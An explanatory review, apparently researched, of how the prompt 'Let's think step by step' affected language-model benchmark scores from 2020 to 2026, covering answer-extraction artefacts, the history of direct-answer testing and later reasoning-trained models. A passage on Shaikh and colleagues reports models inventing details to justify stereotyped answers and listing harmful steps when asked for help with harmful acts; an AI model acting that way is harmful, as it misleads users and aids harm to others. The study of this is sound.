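| Last Letters | 0.2 / not given | 57.6 / not given | 57.4 | 57.4 |
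| Coin Flip (yes or no) | 12.8 / 53.8 | 91.4 / 87.8 | 78.6 | 37.6 |

The two yes-or-no sets stand out. StrategyQA includes questions such as whether JPEG would be a good format for an image of Leonardo's Vitruvian Man. With the default cue, the plain prompt scored 12.7%, which is too far below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing to be explained by a lack of knowledge.

The marking rule probably explains these low scores. According to the appendix, the program put the reply into lower case, removed the punctuation, split the text into words and took the first "yes" or "no" it found. A reply with neither word could not earn a mark, however sensible it was. If 54% of the readable answers were right, as with the other cue, a score of 12.7% would mean that fewer than a quarter of the replies contained a readable answer. The same calculation for Coin Flip gives almost the same fraction.

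This is an inference, since the appendix includes none of the unreadable replies. The alternative is that the model could answer most of the questions correctly but gave the opposite answers, which is hard to believe because it did little better than chance with a different cue. It is still odd that a cue containing "Yes or No" would make the model less likely to write either.

With "The answer is" as the cue, the whole gain on StrategyQA disappears. Kojima and colleagues report no gain on commonsense tasks in their text, although their table shows one of 42 points on StrategyQA. On Coin Flip, about half of the gain disappears and the rest looks real. Each question describes four people who do or don't turn over a coin, and asks whether it is still heads up. The plain prompt scored 53.8% on 500 questions, which is hard to tell from guessing. With the added prompt, the model scored 91.4%,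 which shows it was keeping track of the coin.

"The answer is" was sometimes the worse cue. On Date Understanding, it lowered the plain score from 49.3% to 33.6%. These questions are multiple choice and the marking program looks for a capital letter, so a model that replied with the date itself may have got no credit.

Switching the cue changed scores by at most 5.7 points with "Let's think step by step", against 41.6 with the plain prompt. With the phrase, the model has usually written out a conclusion before it reaches the cue and only has to repeat it. So part of the phrase's effect was to reduce the damage from a badly chosen cue.

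The MultiArith gain remains large against stronger baselines. Using a better cue in the plain prompt reduces the 61-point gain by about four points. Two plain examples raise the model's score to 33.7%, but the score with the phrase is still 45 points higher.

### Tasks where writing steps didn't help

SingleEq and AddSub contain easier arithmetic problems that, according to Kojima and colleagues, don't need several steps. The phrase gained nothing on SingleEq once both methods had their better cue. It lost 2.3 points on AddSub, which is within the noise for a set of 395 questions. These results are what one would expect if the phrase works by letting a model write down intermediate results, since these problems have few.

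Writing out the steps can also introduce mistakes. In one AddSub problem, Melanie buys three video games and already owns four. The model correctly added the three prices to get $22.58, then subtracted $4 for the four games she already owned. In a SingleEq problem about a bake sale, it treated 0.625 of a scoop of sugar as equal to 0.25 of a scoop and gave the difference as zero.

The phrase added only three to five points on SVAMP, though Kojima and colleagues count SVAMP among the sets that need several steps and among those where the phrase did much better. The largest PaLM scored 63.1% both with and without the phrase. It had room to improve, since eight worked examples raised its score to 79.0%.

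The phrase lowered the model's score by 8.0 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, when each method used its better cue. That drop is more than four standard errors. Kojima and colleagues read 50 of the wrong answers and attributed 62% to mistakes of common sense, 28% to mistakes of logic and none to mistakes of fact.

One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model gave the expected answer, a child's room, when given the plain prompt. When the phrase was added, it reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it answered "house". Each step was sound, but the model continued past the best answer. Kojima and colleagues interpret cases like this as evidence that the phrase improves commonsense reasoning in ways the score doesn't measure.

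The marking also favoured the phrase. When the model didn't settle on one answer, it often listed several options, and the program took the first capital letter as the model's answer. For example, when asked what would satisfy someone's curiosity, the model answered "A, B, C, D, or E" and was marked correct because the right option was A. In a sample of 50 answers that the program marked correct, 22% had faulty reasoning, mostly of this kind. A stricter rule would probably have made the loss larger.

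The large gains came on tasks that break into several easy steps, each of which uses the result of the one before. In Tracking Shuffled Objects, three people swap things and the model has to work out who ends up with what. The phrase raised the score from about 31%, which is no better than picking one of the three options at random, to about 53%. In Last Letters, the model has to join the last letters of four names. It answered one of 500 questions correctly with the plain prompt and 288 with the phrase. Even with the phrase, the model could get the last step wrong. In one answer, it correctly found the letters t, k, e and a but joined them as "tkaea".

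Within this range, the phrase had an advantage over worked examples, which have to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues put worked CommonsenseQA examples before MultiArith problems, text-davinci-002 scored 27.0%, compared with 88.2% with arithmetic examples and 78.7% with the phrase. On AQUA-RAT, the same mismatched examples scored 31.9%, close to the phrase's 33.5%. AQUA-RAT is multiple choice, like CommonsenseQA, so the examples at least showed the right answer format.

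### When the right answer is "unknown"

Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022, *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*) tried "Let's think step by step" on questions that, unlike arithmetic problems, have no definite answer for the model to work towards. They turned three existing tests of stereotyping into multiple-choice questions where the correct choice was always some version of "unknown". One question mentions a Mormon man and a Hindu man talking about their families, and asks which has more than one wife. With the plain prompt, the model chose "not enough info". With the phrase added, it wrote that Mormonism allows polygamy and picked the Mormon man.

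The phrase lowered text-davinci-002's score by about 18 points on average across the three tests. The score fell by about 24 points on CrowS-Pairs, which contrasts sentences about different social groups, and by about 6 on BBQ, the source of the question about the two men. The average fall across text-davinci-002 and the versions before and after it was 8.8 points. The newest version, text-davinci-003, gained about two points on average, though its score fell in a third of the comparisons.

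Shaikh and colleagues read 150 replies in which the phrase had turned an acceptable answer into a harmful one. Of those from the stereotype tests, 37% made up details about the question. In one case, both options describe an American soldier recovering in hospital, called Mike in one and Chen Lang in the other. The model wrote that Mike was American but that it could find no information about Chen Lang's nationality, and then chose Mike. Working through an arithmetic problem brings out facts that the question already implies, but here the question implied nothing further, so the model had to invent something.

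The baseline mattered in these tests too. Shaikh and colleagues used two prompt layouts that differed only slightly in formatting. On CrowS-Pairs, text-davinci-001 scored 21% with one layout and 52% with the other when it answered directly. With the phrase added, it scored 24% and 23%, a gain of 3 points with the first layout and a loss of 29 with the second.

They also tested three sizes of model from the same series, using the second layout. The loss on CrowS-Pairs grew with size, from 6 points to 14 to 29. On arithmetic, larger models had gained more from the phrase. Larger models seem to make more use of their own working, which can raise or lower their scores.

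The biggest loss came on 200 questions that openly asked for help with harmful acts, scored by the share of replies that discouraged the act. Text-davinci-003 discouraged it 78% of the time when answering directly, but 25% of the time with the phrase, and often listed the harmful steps in order. The older text-davinci-002 fell only from 19% to 15%, because it rarely discouraged harmful acts even without the phrase.

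Shaikh and colleagues also tried to reverse the drop in scores on the stereotype tests with another prompt addition, a short paragraph that asked the model to treat all groups equally and to choose "unknown" when it lacked information. With that paragraph in place, "Let's think step by step" lowered text-davinci-003's score by about one point on average, but it still lowered text-davinci-002's by almost 12.

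## Why had earlier benchmark tests not asked for written working?

The main tests of large language models in 2020 and 2021 used a direct-answer protocol, in which the model was expected to give its final answer at once, with no written working. "Let's think step by step" could do little under this protocol because the model had nowhere to write the steps. Yet several groups had already found that written working could help, and in February 2021 two researchers published a phrase very close to that one.

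### How direct-answer tests shut out working

OpenAI's tests of the original GPT-3 used the simplest form of the protocol. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. The prompt contained solved examples such as "Q: What is 24 times 42? A: 1008", followed by a new question. Every example went straight from the question to a number, so GPT-3 was likely to do the same. The answer also had to be exactly right, so a reply that began "24 times 40 is 960" would presumably have been marked wrong, even if it went on to reach 1008.

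On multiple-choice tests, GPT-3 didn't write anything. The testers calculated how probable the model found each option and took the highest-scoring one as its answer. Long options tend to be less probable than short ones, so Brown and colleagues usually averaged over the option's tokens. On three tests they used a ratio instead, because it gave better results on practice data:

```
Usual score of option c:   log P(c | examples, question) / (number of tokens in c)

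Score on three tests:      P(c | examples, question) / P(c | "Answer:")
```

Dividing by the probability of the option after a bare "Answer:" keeps an option from winning just because it is a common phrase.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, and used a simpler rule. Every prompt ended with "Answer:", and the model's answer was whichever of A, B, C and D it rated most probable as the next token. In one sample question, 4 daps equal 7 yaps, 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the task is to find how many daps equal 42 baps. A person would probably write down that 42 baps are 70 yaps, then convert those to 40 daps. GPT-3 had to do both conversions before its first token. It answered this question correctly, though its average on high school mathematics was low.

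Adding "Let's think step by step" to an MMLU prompt might have slightly shifted the probabilities of the four answer choices, but the tester would still have read them before the model wrote any steps.

Short output limits also left no room for working. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues tested GPT-3 on MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, each with a full written solution, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). They put eight problems and their final answers in the prompt and let the model write at most 20 tokens. They left out the written solutions "due to space", which is plausible because GPT-3's context window held only 2,048 tokens.

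Even when a model did write out its working, strict marking could hide the benefit. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had a model trace short Python programs line by line. Their marking program looked for the final value under the name "output", but the model kept using "v0", the name in the traced program. Marked that way, the model scored roughly zero. When they accepted "v0", it scored 26.5%, against 11% for direct answers.

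### What testers concluded about reasoning

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. Brown and colleagues concluded that it was reasonably proficient at moderately complex arithmetic. Its errors often came from failing to carry a digit, which they took as a sign that it was calculating rather than retrieving memorized sums.

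GPT-3 solved 29.2% of two-digit multiplications but only 21.3% of problems like 9 × (7 + 5), even though these use single digits. Problems like this have an intermediate result, here 12, that GPT-3 had no chance to write down. That may be why it did badly on them, but Brown and colleagues didn't compare these scores with scores when the model wrote out its working.

On MMLU, nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues speculated that the model learns facts more readily than procedures. It could spell out PEMDAS, the American mnemonic for the order of operations, but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

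In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 152 tasks. They deliberately chose tasks where the model only had to assign probabilities to given text. Twenty measured how well Gopher predicted ordinary writing, and by their account the rest were multiple choice. Gopher improved on smaller models in most subjects, but much less in mathematics and logic, and it did worse than some of them on high school mathematics. They concluded that a larger model alone was unlikely to bring a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

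The most pessimistic forecast was for the MATH benchmark. The largest GPT-3 model scored 5.2% on it, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% if the trend with model size continued. They called for new algorithms.

Rae and colleagues were right, in a narrow sense, that size alone was not enough. In the 2022 results from Kojima and colleagues, larger models did much better on word problems only when they wrote out their steps, and a prompt was enough to make them do so. Gopher's scores could show only a limit on answering without written working, which is easy to mistake for a limit on the model.

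The guess about procedures was partly right. Worked examples greatly raised the original GPT-3's score on MultiArith, which shows that it had learned more about procedures than its direct answers suggested. Even with the examples, it got more than half of these fairly simple problems wrong.

### What direct answers are good for

Hendrycks and colleagues explained that they made MMLU multiple choice because generated text is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric. When the tester compares the probabilities a model gives the four answer options, every question gets a valid answer, and no marking program has to extract it from a paragraph. The method also works on models too weak to write a coherent solution.

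A fixed format also makes models easier to compare. Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with published results for other language models on 124 tasks, which would mean little if each developer had used whatever prompt suited its own model. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 result in which just reordering the examples in the prompt moved GPT-3's score from 54.3% to 93.4% on a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues fixed five examples per subject so that every model would see the same ones.

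Direct answers also measure what a model can produce without writing anything first. That suits a test of knowledge, which was MMLU's main purpose, since a model that doesn't know a date is unlikely to work it out. Some researchers still want direct answers. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to answer MMLU questions without explanation and only the first token was marked. The models had repeated tries, and with only four possible answers, extra tries can raise a score even if the reasoning is no better.

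Using the same score to judge reasoning is a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that testing models without task-specific training made MMLU more like how we examine people, but a person sitting a mathematics exam usually gets scratch paper, and the models had no equivalent.

### Written working before 2022

The idea of having a model write out its reasoning was several years old. Wei and colleagues trace it to Ling and colleagues, who in 2017 used explanations in ordinary language to solve algebra problems. By 2021, researchers had tested it on large language models, with mixed results.

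The MATH researchers came very close to the 2022 experiment in March 2021. They trained GPT-2 models on equal amounts of text in which "Final Answer:" followed the problem and led straight to the answer, and text in which "Full Solution:" led to the complete working. At test time, they could switch between direct answers and written working by changing two words at the end of the prompt.

Asking for written working lowered the score. The largest GPT-2 scored 6.9% when prompted with "Final Answer:" and 5.3% with "Full Solution:". That is about 80 fewer correct answers on 5,000 test problems, a drop of more than three standard errors, so it probably wasn't chance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that an early error threw off everything the model wrote after it. They also thought written working could help once models made fewer such errors.

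Hendrycks and colleagues were right about that, but their comparison used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the 2022 experiments, models of about that size gained little or nothing from "Let's think step by step". They did not report the same comparison for GPT-3, so anyone reading about written working in early 2021 would have found a careful experiment in which it failed.

In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues reported that their model's GSM8K score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to leave out the working. They described the comparison in two sentences at the end of a section on training.

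Cobbe and colleagues also worried about compounding errors, because a model writing a solution has no way to correct its own mistakes and a solution that goes off course soon becomes unrecoverable. They addressed this with the second model, which picked the best of many solutions. A reader could easily have concluded that written working was valuable but needed thousands of human-written solutions and a lot of extra machinery.

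Nye and colleagues, in late 2021, called the space for working a scratchpad. They argued that models struggled with long calculations partly because testers made them do everything in one pass, and they proposed changing the task instead of the model. To evaluate −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, for example, their model wrote the value of each term, −7, 7 and 5, and then the total. Their results, in per cent, include some with no further training at all:

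| Task | How the model learned the format | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating polynomials | Four examples in the prompt | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Evaluating polynomials | Training | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| Simple generated Python programs | Three examples in the prompt | 11 | 26.5 |
| Simple generated Python programs | Training | 20 | 41.5 |
| Python programs written by people | Training on 374 tasks | 10 | 5 |

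The first and third rows matter most here because they show that a large model could use written working after seeing only a few examples in its prompt. But those examples spelled out an exact procedure for one narrow task, which is very different from a general phrase that works on many tasks.

The last row shows that written working could still hurt performance. It could also be too long for the model to write. The model could write at most 512 tokens, and a full trace of the program fitted within that limit for only 212 of the 500 test tasks, so Nye and colleagues left out the rest.

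### A phrase without a score

The closest forerunner of "Let's think step by step" appeared ten months before the scratchpad paper. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) suggested adding "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." to a question. They also suspected that GPT-3 did poorly on MMLU partly because it had to answer with its first token, with no room for working.

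In 2020, GPT-3 users had already posted conversations online in which they guided the model through mathematics problems one step at a time. But a person had to guide the model through each problem, which was impractical for a test with thousands of questions. Reynolds and McDonell thought a fixed phrase could replace that guidance for many tasks.

Their published examples were not very persuasive. In one, GPT-3 had to find f(f(3)), where f(x) = x × x. With the phrase added, it correctly worked out that f(3) is 9, but gave f(f(3)) as 27 instead of 81. In the other, a word-analogy question from a college entrance exam, GPT-3 wrote a sensible four-step plan for choosing an answer but, at least in the printed sample, never chose one.

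Reynolds and McDonell saw that this second kind of failure would be a problem for benchmarks, because a tester wants the model to delay its answer but also needs a program to find that answer afterwards. Their solution was to measure the probability the model assigned to the words "Thus, the correct answer is" after each token, and to insert those words when the probability peaked. The answer prompt that Kojima and colleagues used in 2022 was a cruder version of this method.

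So by February 2021 the phrase and a way to extract the answer were both in print. What was missing was a score. The only benchmark results Reynolds and McDonell reported were for translation from French, and they gave budget and time as the reasons for choosing a single task. Those results did show that prompts with no examples could do better than people thought. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, one GPT-3 model scored 27.9 with ten examples in OpenAI's format and 33.3 with no examples, just the labels "French:" and "English:". (On a smaller model the ten examples came out slightly ahead.)

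The phrase scored 72.2% on MultiArith only in 2022, when Kojima and colleagues tested it as one of 16 prompts. They used text-davinci-002, though, which was much stronger than the original GPT-3 that Reynolds and McDonell had used.

### The baseline that Wei and colleagues left out

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues published their worked examples and compared them with the same examples cut down to bare answers, such as "The answer is 11." Kojima and colleagues pointed out that Wei's team had not reported what the models scored with no examples.

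A worked example shows a model how to solve a type of problem, but it also shows that the reply should contain working. Wei and colleagues' comparison could not separate these two effects. Separating them required prompting a model to write out its steps without showing it how, which Kojima and colleagues started doing in April 2022, about three months later.

Wei and colleagues wrote in the January 2023 revision of their paper that standard prompting provides "only a lower bound on the capabilities of large language models". Their own prompts also turned out to give only a lower bound on some tests. On GSM8K, for example, adding "Let's think step by step" to each worked example raised the score by almost three points.

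### Why nobody measured the phrase sooner

None of these researchers wrote that they had considered testing a general request to show working and decided against it. Their papers describe what they did and a few practical constraints, so any account of their motives is partly guesswork.

The best-documented explanation is that people thought of examples as the way to prompt a model. Kojima and colleagues said that researchers had taken few-shot prompting "as a given" for hard reasoning tasks. Their own method used no examples, so they had an interest in saying this, but earlier results support them. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.6% with no examples and 29.9% with many. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because a model might not know what format the tester wanted. Including examples showed the model the format and made its answer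 easy to find.

That explains why few people bothered with zero-shot prompts, but not why the examples they used gave answers without working. Developers probably left out the working mainly because they wanted to compare new models with old ones, and changing the format would have prevented that. They could still have reported a second score with written working beside the standard one.

Cost and access were obstacles for some researchers. Reynolds and McDonell thanked OpenAI for access to GPT-3, and limits on the company's service stopped them from repeating OpenAI's 64-example translation test. Written working also requires a model to produce much more text. MMLU's 14,079 test questions need only one token each if the tester marks just the first token of the answer. With 128 tokens of working per question, the limit Kojima and colleagues used, the total rises to as much as 1.8 million.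 But OpenAI and Google had their own models, and MultiArith has only 600 problems, so a full run at the same limit would have needed fewer than 77,000 tokens of working.

Another possibility is that researchers thought a specially tuned prompt would be unfair. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Wei and colleagues took care to mention that they had not tuned their eight examples, which suggests they expected readers to object to tuning. But Brown and colleagues at OpenAI openly tuned some of their prompts. They used practice data to choose how many examples to include, and they tried several wordings on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. None worked well, and GPT-3's reported score was 49.4%, no better than guessing. Results like that could well have made researchers think rewording prompts was a waste of time.

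The most convincing explanation may be that testers had much less to gain from asking for working before 2022. In the only published case by then, changing the cue on MATH so that the model wrote out its working instead of answering directly had lowered the score. The 61-point gain on text-davinci-002 went unmeasured for only a matter of weeks, because the model was so new. The original GPT-3 gained about 16 points from the phrase. Assuming OpenAI had not changed that model in the meantime, anyone with access to it could have found this gain at any time since 2020, but the model would still have got four out of five problems wrong.

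## Does asking for steps still help later models?

"Let's think step by step" adds very little to the arithmetic scores of most later models, because they write out their steps without being asked. The steps themselves still help a lot, and scores on open-ended questions drop when a tester stops a model from writing them.

### ChatGPT wrote out its steps unasked

In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2022 experiment on ChatGPT with the same 12 question sets. They used three prompts. The first contained only the question, followed by "A:". The second added the cue from the 2022 answer prompt, and the third used the phrase with the 2022 method's two requests.

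The 2022 study did not test the prompt with only the question, since its plain prompt always ended with a cue for the answer. The question-only prompt shows what a model does when the prompt requests neither steps nor a bare number. When asked how many of a tower's 32 blocks are red if 4 are blue and twice as many are yellow, ChatGPT set up an equation, solved it and answered 20. Two older OpenAI models given the same prompt wrote no working and did not find the answer.

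These are ChatGPT's scores in per cent:

| Question set | Question only | Answer cue | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 91.8 | 79.0 | 96.0 |
| GSM8K | 75.8 | 44.0 | 74.4 |
| AQUA-RAT | 53.5 | 31.1 | 53.9 |
| SVAMP | 81.1 | 76.7 | 78.1 |
| SingleEq | 90.7 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| AddSub | 87.3 | 86.3 | 81.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.2 | 74.0 | 68.3 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 27.7 | 30.7 | 58.9 |

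On GSM8K, adding the phrase scored 1.4 points lower than asking the question alone, a difference within the noise. The phrase still beat the answer cue by 30.4 points, compared with a gain of 30.3 points on text-davinci-002 in 2022, measured against nearly the same cue. A tester who used only the 2022 baseline would therefore have concluded that the phrase helped as much as before.

So there are two gains to measure, and they need different baselines:

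```
gain from the request        =  score(question + phrase)  -  score(question only)

gain from written reasoning  =  score(steps written out)  -  score(answer only)
```

Asking ChatGPT for steps made almost no difference to its GSM8K score, but written reasoning raised the score by about 30 points. The 30-point figure may be too low, because a chat model given an answer cue may still write out the steps.

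The request still added 4.2 points on MultiArith, or about three standard errors. It helped far more on tasks where ChatGPT didn't write steps by default. In one question, Alice, Bob and Claire swap coloured balls. Given only the question, ChatGPT picked the brown ball for Bob without showing any steps. With the request added, it followed the swaps and correctly gave him the red ball, though it lost track of Alice's. On the task of joining the last letters of four names, its score rose from about 3% to 70.4%.

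Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on arithmetic sets like these together with a request for steps, so the model now wrote out steps even without being asked. They point out that OpenAI had disclosed using the GSM8K and MATH training problems for GPT-4. Such training would explain why ChatGPT wrote steps for word problems but not for problems about swapped balls. Training on a broad mix of worked mathematics would also explain it, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

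### Where written reasoning pays

To measure the effect of written reasoning itself, testers have to compare it with answers the model gives without writing out its reasoning first. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for 14 models on 20 datasets in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. Their direct-answer prompts told the models to answer immediately, and they checked that the answers came early in the replies.

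Written reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. The GSM8K gain is larger than the earlier 61-point gain on MultiArith, so written reasoning still helped as much as before on arithmetic. It made almost no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

Sprague and colleagues also collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers at three 2024 conferences. Written reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking coin flips or sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

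The general-knowledge test MMLU seemed to be an exception, but as much as 95% of its gain from asking for steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics, and the sorting depends partly on what the model wrote, but it's hard to see what besides mathematics would produce such a lopsided result.

The researchers then tested which part of the work the steps helped with. They had a model write a short Python program that set out how to solve a problem. The model then either stated the program's result at once or worked through the program in writing, or the researchers ran it on a computer. The program alone usually didn't produce a large gain. Working through it in writing helped much more, and running it on a computer was usually better still. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly with carrying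 out a calculation. This fits the 2022 results, in which the phrase helped most on problems with several intermediate values and little on those with one.

The effect also appears in more recent work. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) tested two small models on 25 tasks. A chain of thought raised the average score from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

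They also got higher scores without a full chain of thought, 85% and 86%, by adjusting the model's hidden state (the numbers it computes internally) once before it began to answer. But they built a separate adjustment for each question from hidden states sorted by whether they led to the correct answer, which a tester can't do when the answer is unknown. The result still suggests that both models could reach many right answers that neither kind of prompt produced.

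### The phrase on twenty later models

The broadest direct test of the request comes from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They gave 20 models the same questions with and without "Let's think step by step". None of the models had built-in reasoning, meaning training to work through a problem at length before answering. Here are six of the GSM8K results, in per cent:

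| Model | Plain prompt | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89.2 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 64.4 | 69.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.3 | 42.4 |

The phrase added 1.1 points on average across all 20 models, raising thirteen scores and lowering seven. Three of the four models that scored lowest without the phrase gained between 4 and 8 points. Excluding those three, the average gain is 0.2 points.

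In 2022, small models were the ones that gained nothing from a request for steps. The most likely reason for the reversal is that today's small models can solve many of these problems when they write out the steps, but they write them out slightly less reliably than larger models unless the prompt includes the request.

The phrase changed scores on other tests much more erratically, probably more because of how answers were marked than how the models reasoned. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, it took Gemma 3 12B from 85.4% to 32.8% and Llama 3.2 3B from 30.2% to 58.6%. Khan and colleagues' marking program, like the one from 2022, took the first token that could be an answer, so it could easily pick the wrong letter when a model discussed the options before choosing one.

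The same problem affects the study's main claim, that telling a model to be an expert in some field works better than the phrase alone. The largest gain, 44 points, came from Gemma 3 12B on the algebra questions of AQuA-RAT. That model scored only 20.9% with the plain prompt and 23.2% with the phrase, close to guessing among five options. Yet it solved about 86% of GSM8K, so the role prompt probably just made its answers readable. The published role scores are also the best of several roles and positions in the prompt, whereas the study tried the phrase only once. Even with that advantage, a fixed role beat the phrase on GSM8K by only about one point on average.

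Results are similar on harder material. For *QuantumBench*, Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) wrote 769 eight-option questions from university courses in quantum science and tried the phrase on ten models without built-in reasoning. Many scores rose, but generally not by much. GPT-4.1 gained the most, but its running cost rose sharply because its replies were so long. Minami and colleagues credit the gain to the model's context window of more than a million tokens. That seems unlikely, because working through one question would use only a tiny part of the window.

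The study also tested models with built-in reasoning at several effort settings. Their accuracy dropped markedly at the minimal setting and recovered a good deal at "low", the next one up. On this one set of questions, cutting back the reasoning therefore hurt these models, even though asking for steps did little for models without built-in reasoning.

### Worked examples lost their advantage too

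In 2022, eight worked examples raised scores more than a phrase telling the model to reason step by step. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that examples no longer gave strong models higher scores than the instruction alone on GSM8K and MATH. All their prompts, with or without examples, included the instruction, so they were testing what examples add to it.

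Adding examples to the prompt usually did not improve the scores of models such as Qwen2.5-72B. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" barely changed that model's score in most tests, which suggests that it made little use of them. Examples still improved the scores of older models, such as LLaMA2-7B.

Some of the apparent benefit of examples came from how answers were scored. Two widely used testing programs took the last number in a reply as the answer, while the prompt told the model to put its answer in a box. Examples led models to use a format the programs could read. When Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring to use the boxed answer, the prompt without examples scored higher than the prompt with them.

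### When the request lowers a score

Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, tested the phrase on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about microscope images and other laboratory data. Here the baseline was a real direct answer, because the prompt asked for the option letter and the model could write at most 32 tokens. With the phrase, it could write up to 8,192, so the comparison could have shown a benefit from written reasoning if there was one.

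Ten of the 15 models improved and five got worse. Overall, the average fell by about half a point. Some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Direct answer | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 34.5 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.7 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.4 | 52.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8 | 45.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 27.9 | 15.2 |

Picking options at random would score 24.7%. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored well below that, so many of its replies probably contained no readable choice. Llama 4 Maverick's nine-point loss is harder to interpret. Lai and colleagues had added the phrase to an instruction that asked for option letters only, so the model received two conflicting requests. In a separate test without the images, Maverick scored 5.9%, which they attributed mainly to its failure to follow instructions. A similar failure could explain the nine-point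 loss.

The small gains elsewhere are easier to explain. Lai and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 100 of its own wrong answers by cause. It attributed 71 to missing knowledge of materials, 27 to misreading the image and one to faulty language or logic. A model's classification of its own mistakes is rough evidence, but if these counts are even approximately right, written steps could have fixed few of the errors.

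### How steps became the default

The phrase became less effective because developers trained models to write out their steps without it. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) describes the first stage, in which developers trained chat models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning. Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, wrote a complete solution when given only the problem. Asking for steps can't add much in that case, and the paper suggests it may interfere by imposing a different style.

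*Exstill* (2026) recounts that by the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train its o1 models to produce a long chain of thought before answering. The strongest open models now do this by default, and several current Claude models do it whenever a problem needs it. OpenAI lets customers choose an effort level from "none" to "max", a setting that now does much of what adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt did in 2022. It bills the reasoning as output.

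This training also changes what the written reasoning contains. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), models trained to think corrected themselves in roughly 21 to 55% of their replies, versus 3 to 15% for comparison models. They tried out hypotheses in 22 to 52% of replies, versus 4 to 18%. Early researchers had worried that a model could never recover from a mistake in its working. Self-correction makes recovery possible, though a model that corrects itself more often isn't necessarily right more often.

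*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026 eye-chart study) reports stopwatch times for models reading which way the symbols on eye-test charts point. Grok typically took 8 seconds in its fast mode and got 64.1% right, while in its thinking mode it took 85 seconds and got 96.6% right. GPT scored 97.0% in 70 seconds in its fast mode, but 93.3% in 104 seconds in its thinking mode. The times include the operator's handling, so they overstate how long the models themselves took, but they show that extra reasoning can add a lot of time, sometimes without improving accuracy.

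### Getting a real direct answer

A tester needs at least three conditions, with the same model and questions, to separate the benefit of asking for steps from the benefit of the reasoning itself: the question with an instruction to answer without reasoning, the question alone, and the question with the phrase that asks for steps. Each condition also needs enough output space and a scoring method that can extract its answers. The first condition is now the hardest to set up, because many models keep reasoning when told not to.

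Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models with thinking mode on, with it off, and with it off plus instructions, including "Think step by step" and strict demands to give only the answer. They used a language model to judge whether each reply contained a step of inference, and it agreed with human annotators 98.8% of the time.

With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out some reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. A tester who compared replies with and without "Think step by step" in that setting would be comparing two sets of replies that nearly all contain reasoning, and could wrongly conclude that reasoning makes no difference.

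Strict instructions to give only an answer worked better. Across the five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled, the share of open-ended replies containing only an answer rose from almost none to about 40%, but accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The 15-point loss may well understate how much reasoning helped, since about 60% of the open-ended replies still contained more than an answer.

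## How did one sentence raise Claude 2.1's retrieval score from 27% to 98%?

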